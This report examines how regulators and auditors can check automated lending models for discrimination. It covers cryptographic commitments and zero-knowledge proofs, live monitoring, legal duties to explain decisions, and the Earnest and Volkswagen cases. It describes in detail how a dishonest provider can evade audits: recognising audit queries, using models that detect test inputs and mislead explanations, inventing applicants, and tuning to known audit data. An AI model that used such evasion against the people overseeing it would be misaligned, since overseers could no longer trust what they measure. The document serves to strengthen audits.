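All these results assume that the provider answers the auditor truthfully. A provider that lies may need to falsify very few answers to hide a gap. In an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to reduce the measured gap between them by 0.01, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026).

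Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, which made scams look rarer than they were. A lender that can recognise an auditor's queries has a similar opportunity to manipulate a fairness audit, although the Meta case didn't involve one.

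An auditor needs some outside knowledge to detect such lies, such as the private dataset of correct outcomes that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proposed for checking a provider's answers. In their experiments, providers could lower the apparent gap by 10 to 20 percentage points by applying ordinary fairness algorithms to the answers they gave the auditor instead of to the deployed model.

The check also depends on whether the correct outcomes in the auditor's data show a gap between the groups. If they don't, then in the researchers' mathematical model the auditor has no chance of catching a provider that removes the gap in its answers in the least conspicuous way, because the altered answers stay close enough to the correct ones to seem honest. Private data are most useful when an honest model would be expected to show a gap and the provider's answers don't.

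A second source of answers avoids this difficulty. In the two-source audit by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the more answers a company changes for regulators, the more mismatches it creates with what ordinary users see. The auditor has to get the estimate of innocent mismatches from an outside source, such as a census, because the company could exaggerate the rate until its lies looked like normal noise.

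The auditor must also look like an ordinary user when collecting the second set of answers, for example by changing internet addresses. This is easier on a social network than at a lender, where submitting a realistic application may require a real person's identity and credit history. The auditor could instead ask recent applicants to share the decisions they received.

### Hiding which answers the auditor will check

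Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues instead try to stop the provider from knowing which answers matter. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of applicants.
2. The provider records its decision about each of them and can't change these records later.
3. The auditor retrieves a random selection of the decisions through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which records someone has looked up.
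4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks a few planted cases, called canaries, whose true answers it already knows.

The lookups take milliseconds except in very large databases. In simulations on COMPAS, credit-default and online hate speech data, hiding the selection often roughly doubled the calculated chance of catching a provider that tried to conceal half its gap.

That improvement is probably too optimistic. To lower the gap by a given amount, a provider must change the same share of answers in the pool as in a known sample with the same mix of groups. Hiding the selection raises that share only because the provider needs a safety margin in case the auditor draws an unlucky sample. For race in COMPAS, the paper's formula gives a margin of 0.113, but the audit's threshold is 0.082, so the provider would have to push the gap below zero. The auditor selects half the pool of 2,778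 people, so the gap in the selection would typically differ from the pool's by no more than about 0.02. A provider could therefore pass with a much smaller margin.

The audit relies mainly on the canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source. Without them, the provider could label the entire pool with a fairer model than the one its customers face.

### Monitoring live decisions

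A provider can't fake its decisions about real applicants without changing what happens to them. Auditors can therefore learn more by repeatedly sampling live decisions than by running one large test. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reduces the number of queries an auditor needs, but it has the limits of the usual approach. It assumes a fixed model, and its conclusions apply only to the auditor's own pool of cases.

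Checking repeatedly creates a statistical problem. A conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually accuse a fair lender if the auditor keeps rerunning it on new data. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and looks at one man's and one woman's decision at a time. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the money by

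1 + λ · (man's decision − woman's decision)

An approval counts as 1, a refusal as 0, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.4, the money grows by 40% if the lender approved only the man, shrinks by 40% if it approved only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the lender approves men and women at equal rates, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks.

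At a lender that approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the auditor would typically reach £20 after about 76 pairs. If the lender changed its model and the rates became 80% and 20%, about 15 pairs would be enough. In the actual method, the auditor adjusts the bet size λ after each pair, so the bets stay small while there is no sign of a gap. The test remains valid when the model or the population changes, and the auditor can also set it to tolerate a small gap.

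The decisions must come from applicants or from records that the provider can't edit. If the provider selects the decisions, it can choose a misleading sample, as Lafargue and colleagues showed. Applicants who volunteer their decisions may not be representative either.

A firm that rents out a language model may change it without consulting the companies that use it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends that these companies use a fixed version where possible, record which version answered each request, and repeat the audit whenever the version changes.

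Live monitoring can show that a gap exists, but not how the provider arrived at its model. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor can't tell from queries alone that someone edited a model's parameters by hand, but could find out with the code and training data. Even with that access, the auditor couldn't detect that a provider had picked a convenient model from many, as in X-hacking, unless the provider had registered its search plan in advance.

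## Binding the audited model to the deployed one with cryptography

A provider that keeps its model secret can replace it after an audit, or explain one model while another makes the decisions. Cryptography can prevent both without making the model public. The provider, such as a lender, publishes a value that fixes its model, then proves to auditors and applicants that particular statements about this model are true.

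### Fixing a model without revealing it

The published value is a **commitment**. A simple way to make one is with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters:

commitment = H(model, r)

H is the hash function, and r is a long random number that the lender keeps secret. A commitment needs two properties:

- **Hiding** means that the commitment reveals nothing about the model. If the lender's model were just an income threshold and the lender hashed it without r, a competitor could hash every amount from £1 to £100,000 and see which result matched.
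- **Binding** means that the lender can't find a different model with the same commitment. Such models may exist, but finding one would take more computing power than anyone has.

If a court later orders the lender to hand over its model and r, the court can recompute the commitment to check whether the lender has replaced the model. To check a model that stays secret, an auditor also needs zero-knowledge proofs.

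### Proving statements about a secret model

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, the lender could prove that its committed model refuses a particular applicant without disclosing any of the model's weights. The lender can always produce a valid proof of a true statement, but has only a negligible chance of producing one for a false statement.

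In many systems, the lender writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations, encodes the numbers in polynomials and commits to them. Two of these polynomials are identical if every equation holds and different if any equation fails. The auditor picks a random point and checks whether the two have the same value there. Different polynomials of degree d can match at no more than d points, so with a degree of one million and about 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false calculation would pass less than once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. The lender also mixes in random numbers so that the auditor learns nothing about the model from the values at the chosen point.

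The lender can combine commitments and proofs as follows:

1. It publishes a commitment to its model.
2. It proves to the auditor that the committed model has some property, such as a parity gap below 0.05 on a given set of applicants. The auditor then signs the commitment.
3. With each decision, it sends the applicant a proof that the committed model produced this decision from the applicant's data.

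If the lender swapped the model after the audit, it could no longer produce valid proofs for its decisions. An auditor with query access alone can't rule out such a swap. The proofs only work if the applicant knows all the inputs. If the model also used a score from a credit bureau, the bureau would have to sign that score so that the lender couldn't invent it.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) were early advocates of using technical tools like these to oversee automated decisions. The abstract for a talk of the same title by Kroll describes a protocol that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a decision policy operated validly even if all or part of it stays secret. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in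 broader social processes and not in the code. For example, the lender that refuses everyone in a mostly Black postcode area could truthfully prove that it applied the same rule to every applicant.

### Proving that an explanation is correct

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this approach to LIME explanations:

1. The lender commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
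2. The applicant submits their data and a random number of their own. The sum of the two numbers determines all the altered copies that LIME will use.
3. The lender runs the model on the applicant and the copies, fits LIME's linear model, and sends the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant checks the proof, which covers the choice of copies, the model's answers about them, their weights and the linear fit.

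Neither side can control the sum of the two random numbers, so the lender can't rerun LIME until gender happens to drop out of the top features.

Finding the best linear model inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so ExpProof lets the lender find a model beforehand and proves only that it is close enough to the best. For this type of problem, a known formula gives a lower bound on the objective that LIME minimises. If the lender's solution scores 10.02 and the bound is 10.00, no other solution can be more than 0.02 better.

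The researchers tested ExpProof on Adult Income, German Credit and a credit-default dataset. The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests with five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 altered copies of the input and named five features. The table gives the average computational overhead for the neural networks with the version of LIME that the researchers consider most practical, and with BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there. BorderLIME helps when an applicant is so far from the threshold that all the altered copies in ordinary LIME get the same answer.

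| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes for every version of standard LIME. If each proof took 1.17 minutes, a lender with 10,000 applications a day would need about eight servers like the one in the experiment. That seems affordable, but the models were tiny compared with those of online lenders. The proof system also required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

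ExpProof stops a lender from altering an explanation, or from deciding with one model and explaining another, as in the bouncer problem. It doesn't stop the lender from choosing convenient settings for LIME before committing to them, so an auditor should insist on public, standard settings.

ExpProof also doesn't help if the committed model is designed to mislead LIME. If a scaffolded model caused LIME to report a decoy feature instead of gender, ExpProof would correctly prove that LIME had reported the decoy. The model's architecture is public in ExpProof, which might expose a separate component that recognises LIME's queries, but not a single network trained to behave the same way.

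Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent such attacks and suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training. This would show that the lender had followed a stated training procedure that included no extra penalty for revealing gender. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the first such proof for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree model for tabular data. The proof shows that the lender trained the model correctly on a committed dataset, but not that the dataset had not been manipulated.

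### Proving that a model is fair

A lender can also directly prove something about the fairness of its decisions. The methods differ in what they count as fair and whose data they cover. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) covers the training of decision trees, while *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a personal certificate. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) checks decisions that customers have received, and *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's weights and population statistics.

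| Method | What the lender proves | Data covered | Models | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Training kept differences between groups within set limits | The lender's own training data | Decision trees and forests | Under 2 minutes |
| FairProof | Changing gender would not change this decision, even with small changes to other features | One applicant | Neural networks with two very small hidden layers | 1.17 minutes per applicant on German Credit |
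| OATH | The parity gap is below a limit | A calibration dataset, then customers' queries | Any model that produces a score | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus an audit of about 83 minutes for logistic regression |
| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap between groups' average scores | Any population that matches the given statistics | Logistic regression and neural networks with up to 47 million parameters | 343 seconds for the largest |

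Confidential-PROFITT uses a training algorithm that builds fairness into the decision tree. It supports demographic parity and equalized odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups both among people who would repay and among people who wouldn't. The lender commits to the tree and its training data, then proves that the paths of the training cases through the tree stay within the fairness limits. The guarantee depends on the quality of the training data, which the lender chooses.

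**FairProof** uses a notion called local individual fairness. Its certificate for an applicant x* is a distance ε such that

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*)

The distance leaves out gender. Anyone whose other features are within ε of the applicant's must therefore get the same decision, whatever their gender.

Suppose a lender approves men who earn at least £30,000 and women who earn at least £50,000. A woman who earns £40,000 has an ε of zero, because a man with her income would be approved. A woman who earns £25,000 has an ε of £5,000, because a man would need to earn that much more to be approved. But a small ε isn't necessarily a sign of discrimination. If the threshold were £50,000 for everyone, a woman who earned £49,000 would have an ε of £1,000.

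The certificate also misses proxies because it treats differences in postcode or working hours as legitimate. The postcode lender, which never uses race, could give every applicant a positive ε despite its parity gap of 0.60.

FairProof's computation grows quickly with network size. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) created similar proofs for networks with 2.9 million parameters in about five minutes and checked them in ten seconds. These networks recognised handwritten digits, and the proofs showed that small changes to an image wouldn't change the answer. On one of FairProof's own networks for Adult Income, the newer method took about half as long as FairProof. The timings exclude hiding the model, which the researchers expect to increase them by only a small constant factor.

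**OATH** is the only one of the four that measures the parity gap among the people the model actually judged. It has three phases:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the parity gap on a calibration dataset is below the limit.
2. After each decision, the applicant's software sends the auditor a hash of the application and the decision. The lender can't alter its record later without creating a mismatch.
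3. The lender proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor picks ν decisions from each group at random, and the lender proves that each one came from the committed model and matches the applicant's hash.

The auditor doesn't have to check every decision, because hiding a gap requires many false records. If the lender falsifies a share a of men's decisions and a share b of women's, it can change the gap by at most a + b. To hide an amount ε, it must therefore falsify at least ε/2 of the decisions in one of the groups. The chance of catching it is at least

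1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 100 checks in each group, an auditor would have at least a 99.4% chance of catching a lender that hid 0.10 of its gap. Franzese and colleagues used 7,600 checks in total, which would give a lender about a five-in-a-billion chance of hiding even 0.01 undetected. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of applicants.

The computation required depends heavily on the model. For logistic regression, the whole audit ran on a laptop. For a large image-recognition network, Franzese and colleagues put the time to prove one answer at about nine minutes, so 7,600 checks would take about 47 days on one machine.

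OATH also assumes that the lender doesn't create fake applicants. Suppose it has 500 real applicants of each gender and approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If it invented another 500 of each and approved half of the invented men and half of the invented women, the measured gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. The auditor would need an independent way to confirm that the applicants were real.

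Lending law may be a bigger obstacle. OATH requires data on each applicant's group, and it makes the model fair by setting a separate approval threshold for each group. US rules against collecting or using protected characteristics would prevent a lender from using this version for ordinary consumer loans.

FairZK is fast because it doesn't need to prove individual decisions. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000 of income, and men earn £5,000 more than women on average. Men's average score is then 0.05 higher, whoever the individual applicants are. A neural network doesn't combine features this simply, so FairZK also uses the largest distance between any person's values and their group's average. It uses these figures and the model's weights to calculate an upper limit on the gap between the groups.

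Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the population figures from a census, but a lender's applicants may differ from the general population. Their formula also measures the gap between average scores, which can be much smaller than the gap in approvals. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the gap in scores would be only 0.02, but a lender that approved scores of at least 0.50 would approve every man and no woman.

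### When the lender knows the audit data

A proof about a fixed set of applicants doesn't show how the model treats anyone else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that this can make a certificate worthless. If the lender knows the audit data before it commits to a model, it can prepare one that behaves well on those cases and badly on others from the same population.

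On three datasets, the models had almost no parity gap on the audit data but a gap close to 1 on new data. In another test, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new cases. The cryptography worked correctly throughout, and the certified model was the one in use.

A proof of training wouldn't solve this problem, because the lender could follow the approved procedure on data it had prepared for the purpose. Luck and colleagues also prove that such data can pass when the auditor compares it with the audit data using Welch's t-test, a common test for a difference between averages.

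A review of nine schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy found six of them at least partly exposed. For three of the six, the problem depends on how an auditor uses the scheme. Their papers don't say clearly when the provider learns the audit data, but they suggest using public datasets, which a provider could study in advance.

Four of the nine schemes certify fairness. Two of these are exposed, Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA, in the second of which the provider supplies the audit data itself. FairProof avoids the problem because each certificate concerns the applicant who receives it. OATH's first phase is exposed if the lender chooses the calibration data, but the later audit of customers' queries would reveal the gap. FairZK wasn't in the review. Its limit applies to any group matching the population figures, so the lender has no list of cases to prepare for.

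The remedy is to make the audit data independent of the model. The auditor draws a random sample from the relevant population and reveals it only after the lender has committed to its model. Luck and colleagues calculate that, in an accuracy audit, 10,000 cases give the auditor at least a 99.9% chance of passing a model whose error rate is within the limit, and at least a 99.9% chance of rejecting one that exceeds the limit by more than four percentage points. Halving that four-point margin takes 40,000 cases. Luck and colleagues give a similar method for the parity gap.

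The lender sees the data during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse it for the lender's next model. A lender that updated its model every month would need a fresh sample each time. The auditor should also limit repeated attempts. If each unfair model had a 5% chance of passing by luck, a lender that submitted 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one certified.

### Trusted hardware as a cheaper alternative

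Zero-knowledge proofs add a lot of computation. For Zhong and colleagues' larger networks, creating a proof took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running the same check without hiding the model. Trusted hardware avoids most of this extra computation. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The lender loads its model into the enclave together with a program the auditor has approved. The processor then uses a built-in key to sign a statement that identifies the program.

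The program can add the model's hash to every decision and explanation it signs, so an applicant can check that both came from the audited model. This is much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof for each decision, so it is more realistic for large models.

However, the auditor then has to trust the processor and its manufacturer. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, and attacks are easier for someone with physical access to the machine, who in an audit could be the lender. A lender that obtained the signing key could sign false results, and an applicant could not tell. The auditor could reduce this risk by requiring the lender to run its model in a data centre that an independent company controls.

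Trusted hardware also doesn't solve the same problems of model design and data. An enclave that ran LIME on a scaffolded model would sign the misleading explanation, and a lender that knew the audit data in advance could still prepare for it.

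## What the law asks of explanations and what auditors need

EU and US law both require companies to give truthful explanations of some automated decisions. The people who receive these explanations usually can't check them, so authorities and courts have to.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing them credit. The leading judgment on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22).

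The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company gave her a score that showed very good credit and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false and asked the EU court whether CK had a right to enough information to check it.

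The EU court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. For a credit score, the court suggested that a company could meet this standard by telling people how much different data would have changed the result.

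This is a kind of counterfactual, which leaves the company a lot of choice. A lender whose model uses gender as an input couldn't lawfully conceal that. But a lender that refuses everyone in a mostly Black postcode area could truthfully explain, without mentioning race, that a different postcode would have led to approval.

The Austrian court's expert had proposed a way for CK to check her explanation. Dun & Bradstreet would disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It would also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

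The EU court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference the Austrian court confirmed between the real assessment and the one the company had given CK, but it didn't directly decide whether people have a right to verify an explanation. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

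An authority or court can therefore compare an explanation with the real calculation, but this will usually happen only after a complaint. CK had reason to be suspicious because her good score contradicted the refusal, but someone who receives a plausible false explanation may never complain. A company that gives a false explanation has failed in its duty, and the person can sue and seek compensation, but this can take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling in 2025.

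### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, such as when a loan officer follows a model's score.

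As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delayed parts of the Act, left the article unchanged, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date also stayed the same. But under the Omnibus, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then, and an applicant could reply that the article refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

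Older models may remain exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to most high-risk systems already in use on the new date only if their design later changes significantly.

Article 86 doesn't require anyone to check the explanations. The national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act could check them, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), most member states were not on track to set up these authorities by the August 2026 deadline. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain a system's documentation through the authorities. Member states must set penalties for any breach of the Act, and a false explanation would presumably count as a breach.

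### The reasons US lenders must give

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

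The lender can also choose how to select the reasons. It may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant has these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 22 | 24 |

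Compared with people who just passed, she is 4 points short on postcode and 10 on length of residence, so length of residence is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points short on postcode and 12 on length of residence, so postcode is the main reason. A lender that scores many factors but lists only four reasons could choose the comparison that keeps postcode off the list. Choosing the comparison group is similar to choosing a background sample for SHAP. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) notes that this guidance had not changed materially in over 20 years, despite the spread of AI models.

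Federal examiners can check whether the reasons are true. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of auto lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders were not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, but they had been sending out reasons without confirming that their methods for selecting them produced accurate results. The examiners told them to test those methods.

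Federal oversight has since weakened. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew two circulars on the reasons lenders must give, including one about complex algorithms. The law still requires lenders to give accurate reasons.

The CFPB also removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under this doctrine, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the change was due to take effect on 21 July 2026, and the CFPB had already shifted the focus of its supervision to direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

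The change makes fairwashing more useful to a dishonest lender. A regulator who can no longer establish liability from a gap in outcomes alone needs evidence of what caused the gap, and a misleading explanation can hide that evidence.

### False explanations outside research

The evidence that fairwashing works comes from experiments. Dun & Bradstreet's disputed explanation is a real case that resembles fairwashing in one respect, but the dispute was about creditworthiness, not discrimination. A case against the US student lender Earnest is closer because it combined allegations of inaccurate reasons with allegations of racial disparities.

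Earnest agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle a case with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that, until 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of each applicant's college. Using this rate was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

When Earnest's employees refused an application, they had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that the models used. If the real reason was missing, employees chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it reached its decision.

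Earnest denies the allegations, and the state didn't allege that the company had designed the menu to hide discrimination, so the case isn't a proven example of fairwashing. It suggests that false reasons can conceal a factor with a discriminatory effect even if nobody intends them to. An applicant who received the wrong reason would have had no cause to question the use of her college's default rate. The state found the problem by investigating the company's systems and internal messages.

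Even if fairwashing were common, there might be few proven cases. Applicants who are successfully deceived have no reason to complain, and an investigator who finds a false explanation still has to show that it was deliberate.

### How Volkswagen was caught

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a proven case of a product that behaved differently when tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation from September 2015 describes software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. A scaffolded model works in much the same way, except that it detects artificial applicants instead of a laboratory test.

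Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, instead put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it, which suggested road driving alone didn't explain the excess.

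For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception only after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

Measuring a lender's decisions about real applicants is the equivalent of a road test, but it is harder than testing a car. Anyone can buy or rent a Volkswagen, while an auditor needs the lender's help to run its model on real customers. A car's nitrogen oxide emissions can also be checked against a legal limit, whereas a gap in approval rates may have a legitimate cause.

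### What each level of access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a system. Queries can reveal individual failures but show little of the general pattern behind them. They also don't let the auditor study a system's components separately, and explanations based on them are often unreliable. With the model's weights, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently and examine the model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information about how the developer built and tested the system.

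For an audit of discrimination, each kind of access answers different questions:

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can check | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Individual explanations and decisions | Whether they contradict one another | Any discrimination that fits the stated reasons |
| Answers to queries | Whether changing gender or postcode changes the answer | Whether customers face the same model |
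| Data on real applicants and decisions | The parity gap, and whether a sample is representative | The cause of the gap, and applicants missing from the data |
| Weights and code | Whether a component recognises test queries | Why the developers built the model this way |
| Training records | Whether training penalised attention to gender, and which models the provider rejected | Anything the provider didn't record or has deleted |

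Combining these kinds of access makes an audit much stronger. An auditor who has an old application and the weights of the model that decided it can rerun the decision and check whether the stated reasons match it. Earnest's settlement requires the company to keep most of the records needed for this, including each model's parameters, training data and dates of use. The company must also keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction and the final decision.

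Providers have serious arguments for secrecy. A competitor could copy a model that was expensive to develop, and applicants who knew the exact formula could manipulate their data to get approved. Training records also contain other customers' personal information.

These arguments are much stronger against publication than against a confidential audit. The GDPR already binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, and the EU court's procedure for trade secrets relies on confidential review. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or through secure remote access. Cryptographic proofs can verify some claims without revealing the model. A confidential audit could still lead to a leak, but refusing all access leaves the provider's claims about its model largely untested.

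### Should explanations count as evidence?

Some researchers think explanations should not count as evidence of fairness. Bordt and colleagues reject post hoc explanations as such evidence in disputes between a provider and the people it judges. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post hoc method can certify that a model reasons fairly, because answering this causal question requires more than observed data. Their argument is stronger against certifying a model than against using explanations to find problems, since an auditor with query access can also run experiments, such as changing an applicant's gender.

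A fair-looking explanation may be almost useless as evidence that a lender is fair. Suppose 30% of lenders discriminate, and 95% of the others produce fair-looking explanations. If only 20% of the discriminating lenders can produce them, such an explanation lowers the probability that a lender discriminates from 30% to 8%. If fairwashing raises that 20% to 90%, the probability falls only to 29%.

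The explanation may still reassure people who don't know this. Huang and Hooker, who call the practice interpretability arbitrage, warn that a company's board may approve a model because of its plots without examining the decisions it will make. They recommend keeping explanations but treating them as signals rather than proof, and checking them with several methods and against individual cases.

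Explanations are most useful as leads when the auditor chooses the method and the data and has direct access to the model. If an examiner finds a racial gap at a lender whose model uses a thousand variables, attributions can suggest which to investigate first. The examiner can then retrain the model without a suspicious variable and see whether the gap shrinks. A misleading attribution might waste the examiner's time or hide the most important variable, but it wouldn't clear the lender, because the gap would remain.

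Another view is that regulators should test outcomes and leave explanations for the people affected. In the CFPB's examinations of credit card lenders, for example, examiners first measured outcomes and found that Black and Hispanic applicants did disproportionately worse than white applicants. They then used open-source tools to build alternative models with the same type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. This is evidence that much of the disparity was avoidable, and the examiners didn't need to rely on the lenders' explanations to get it.

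Outcome tests require data on each applicant's group, which lenders often lack. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus lets more companies, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Outcome tests also can't prove intent, which now matters more under US federal lending rules. The most convincing approach is therefore to measure outcomes first and then use explanations to investigate the causes of any gap.

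Individuals would still need explanations to correct errors in their data or contest a decision. A false reason could lead an applicant to spend months fixing the wrong problem, so regulators should check these explanations too. Regulators could rerun a random sample of refusals, without waiting for complaints, and compare the results with the reasons applicants received.
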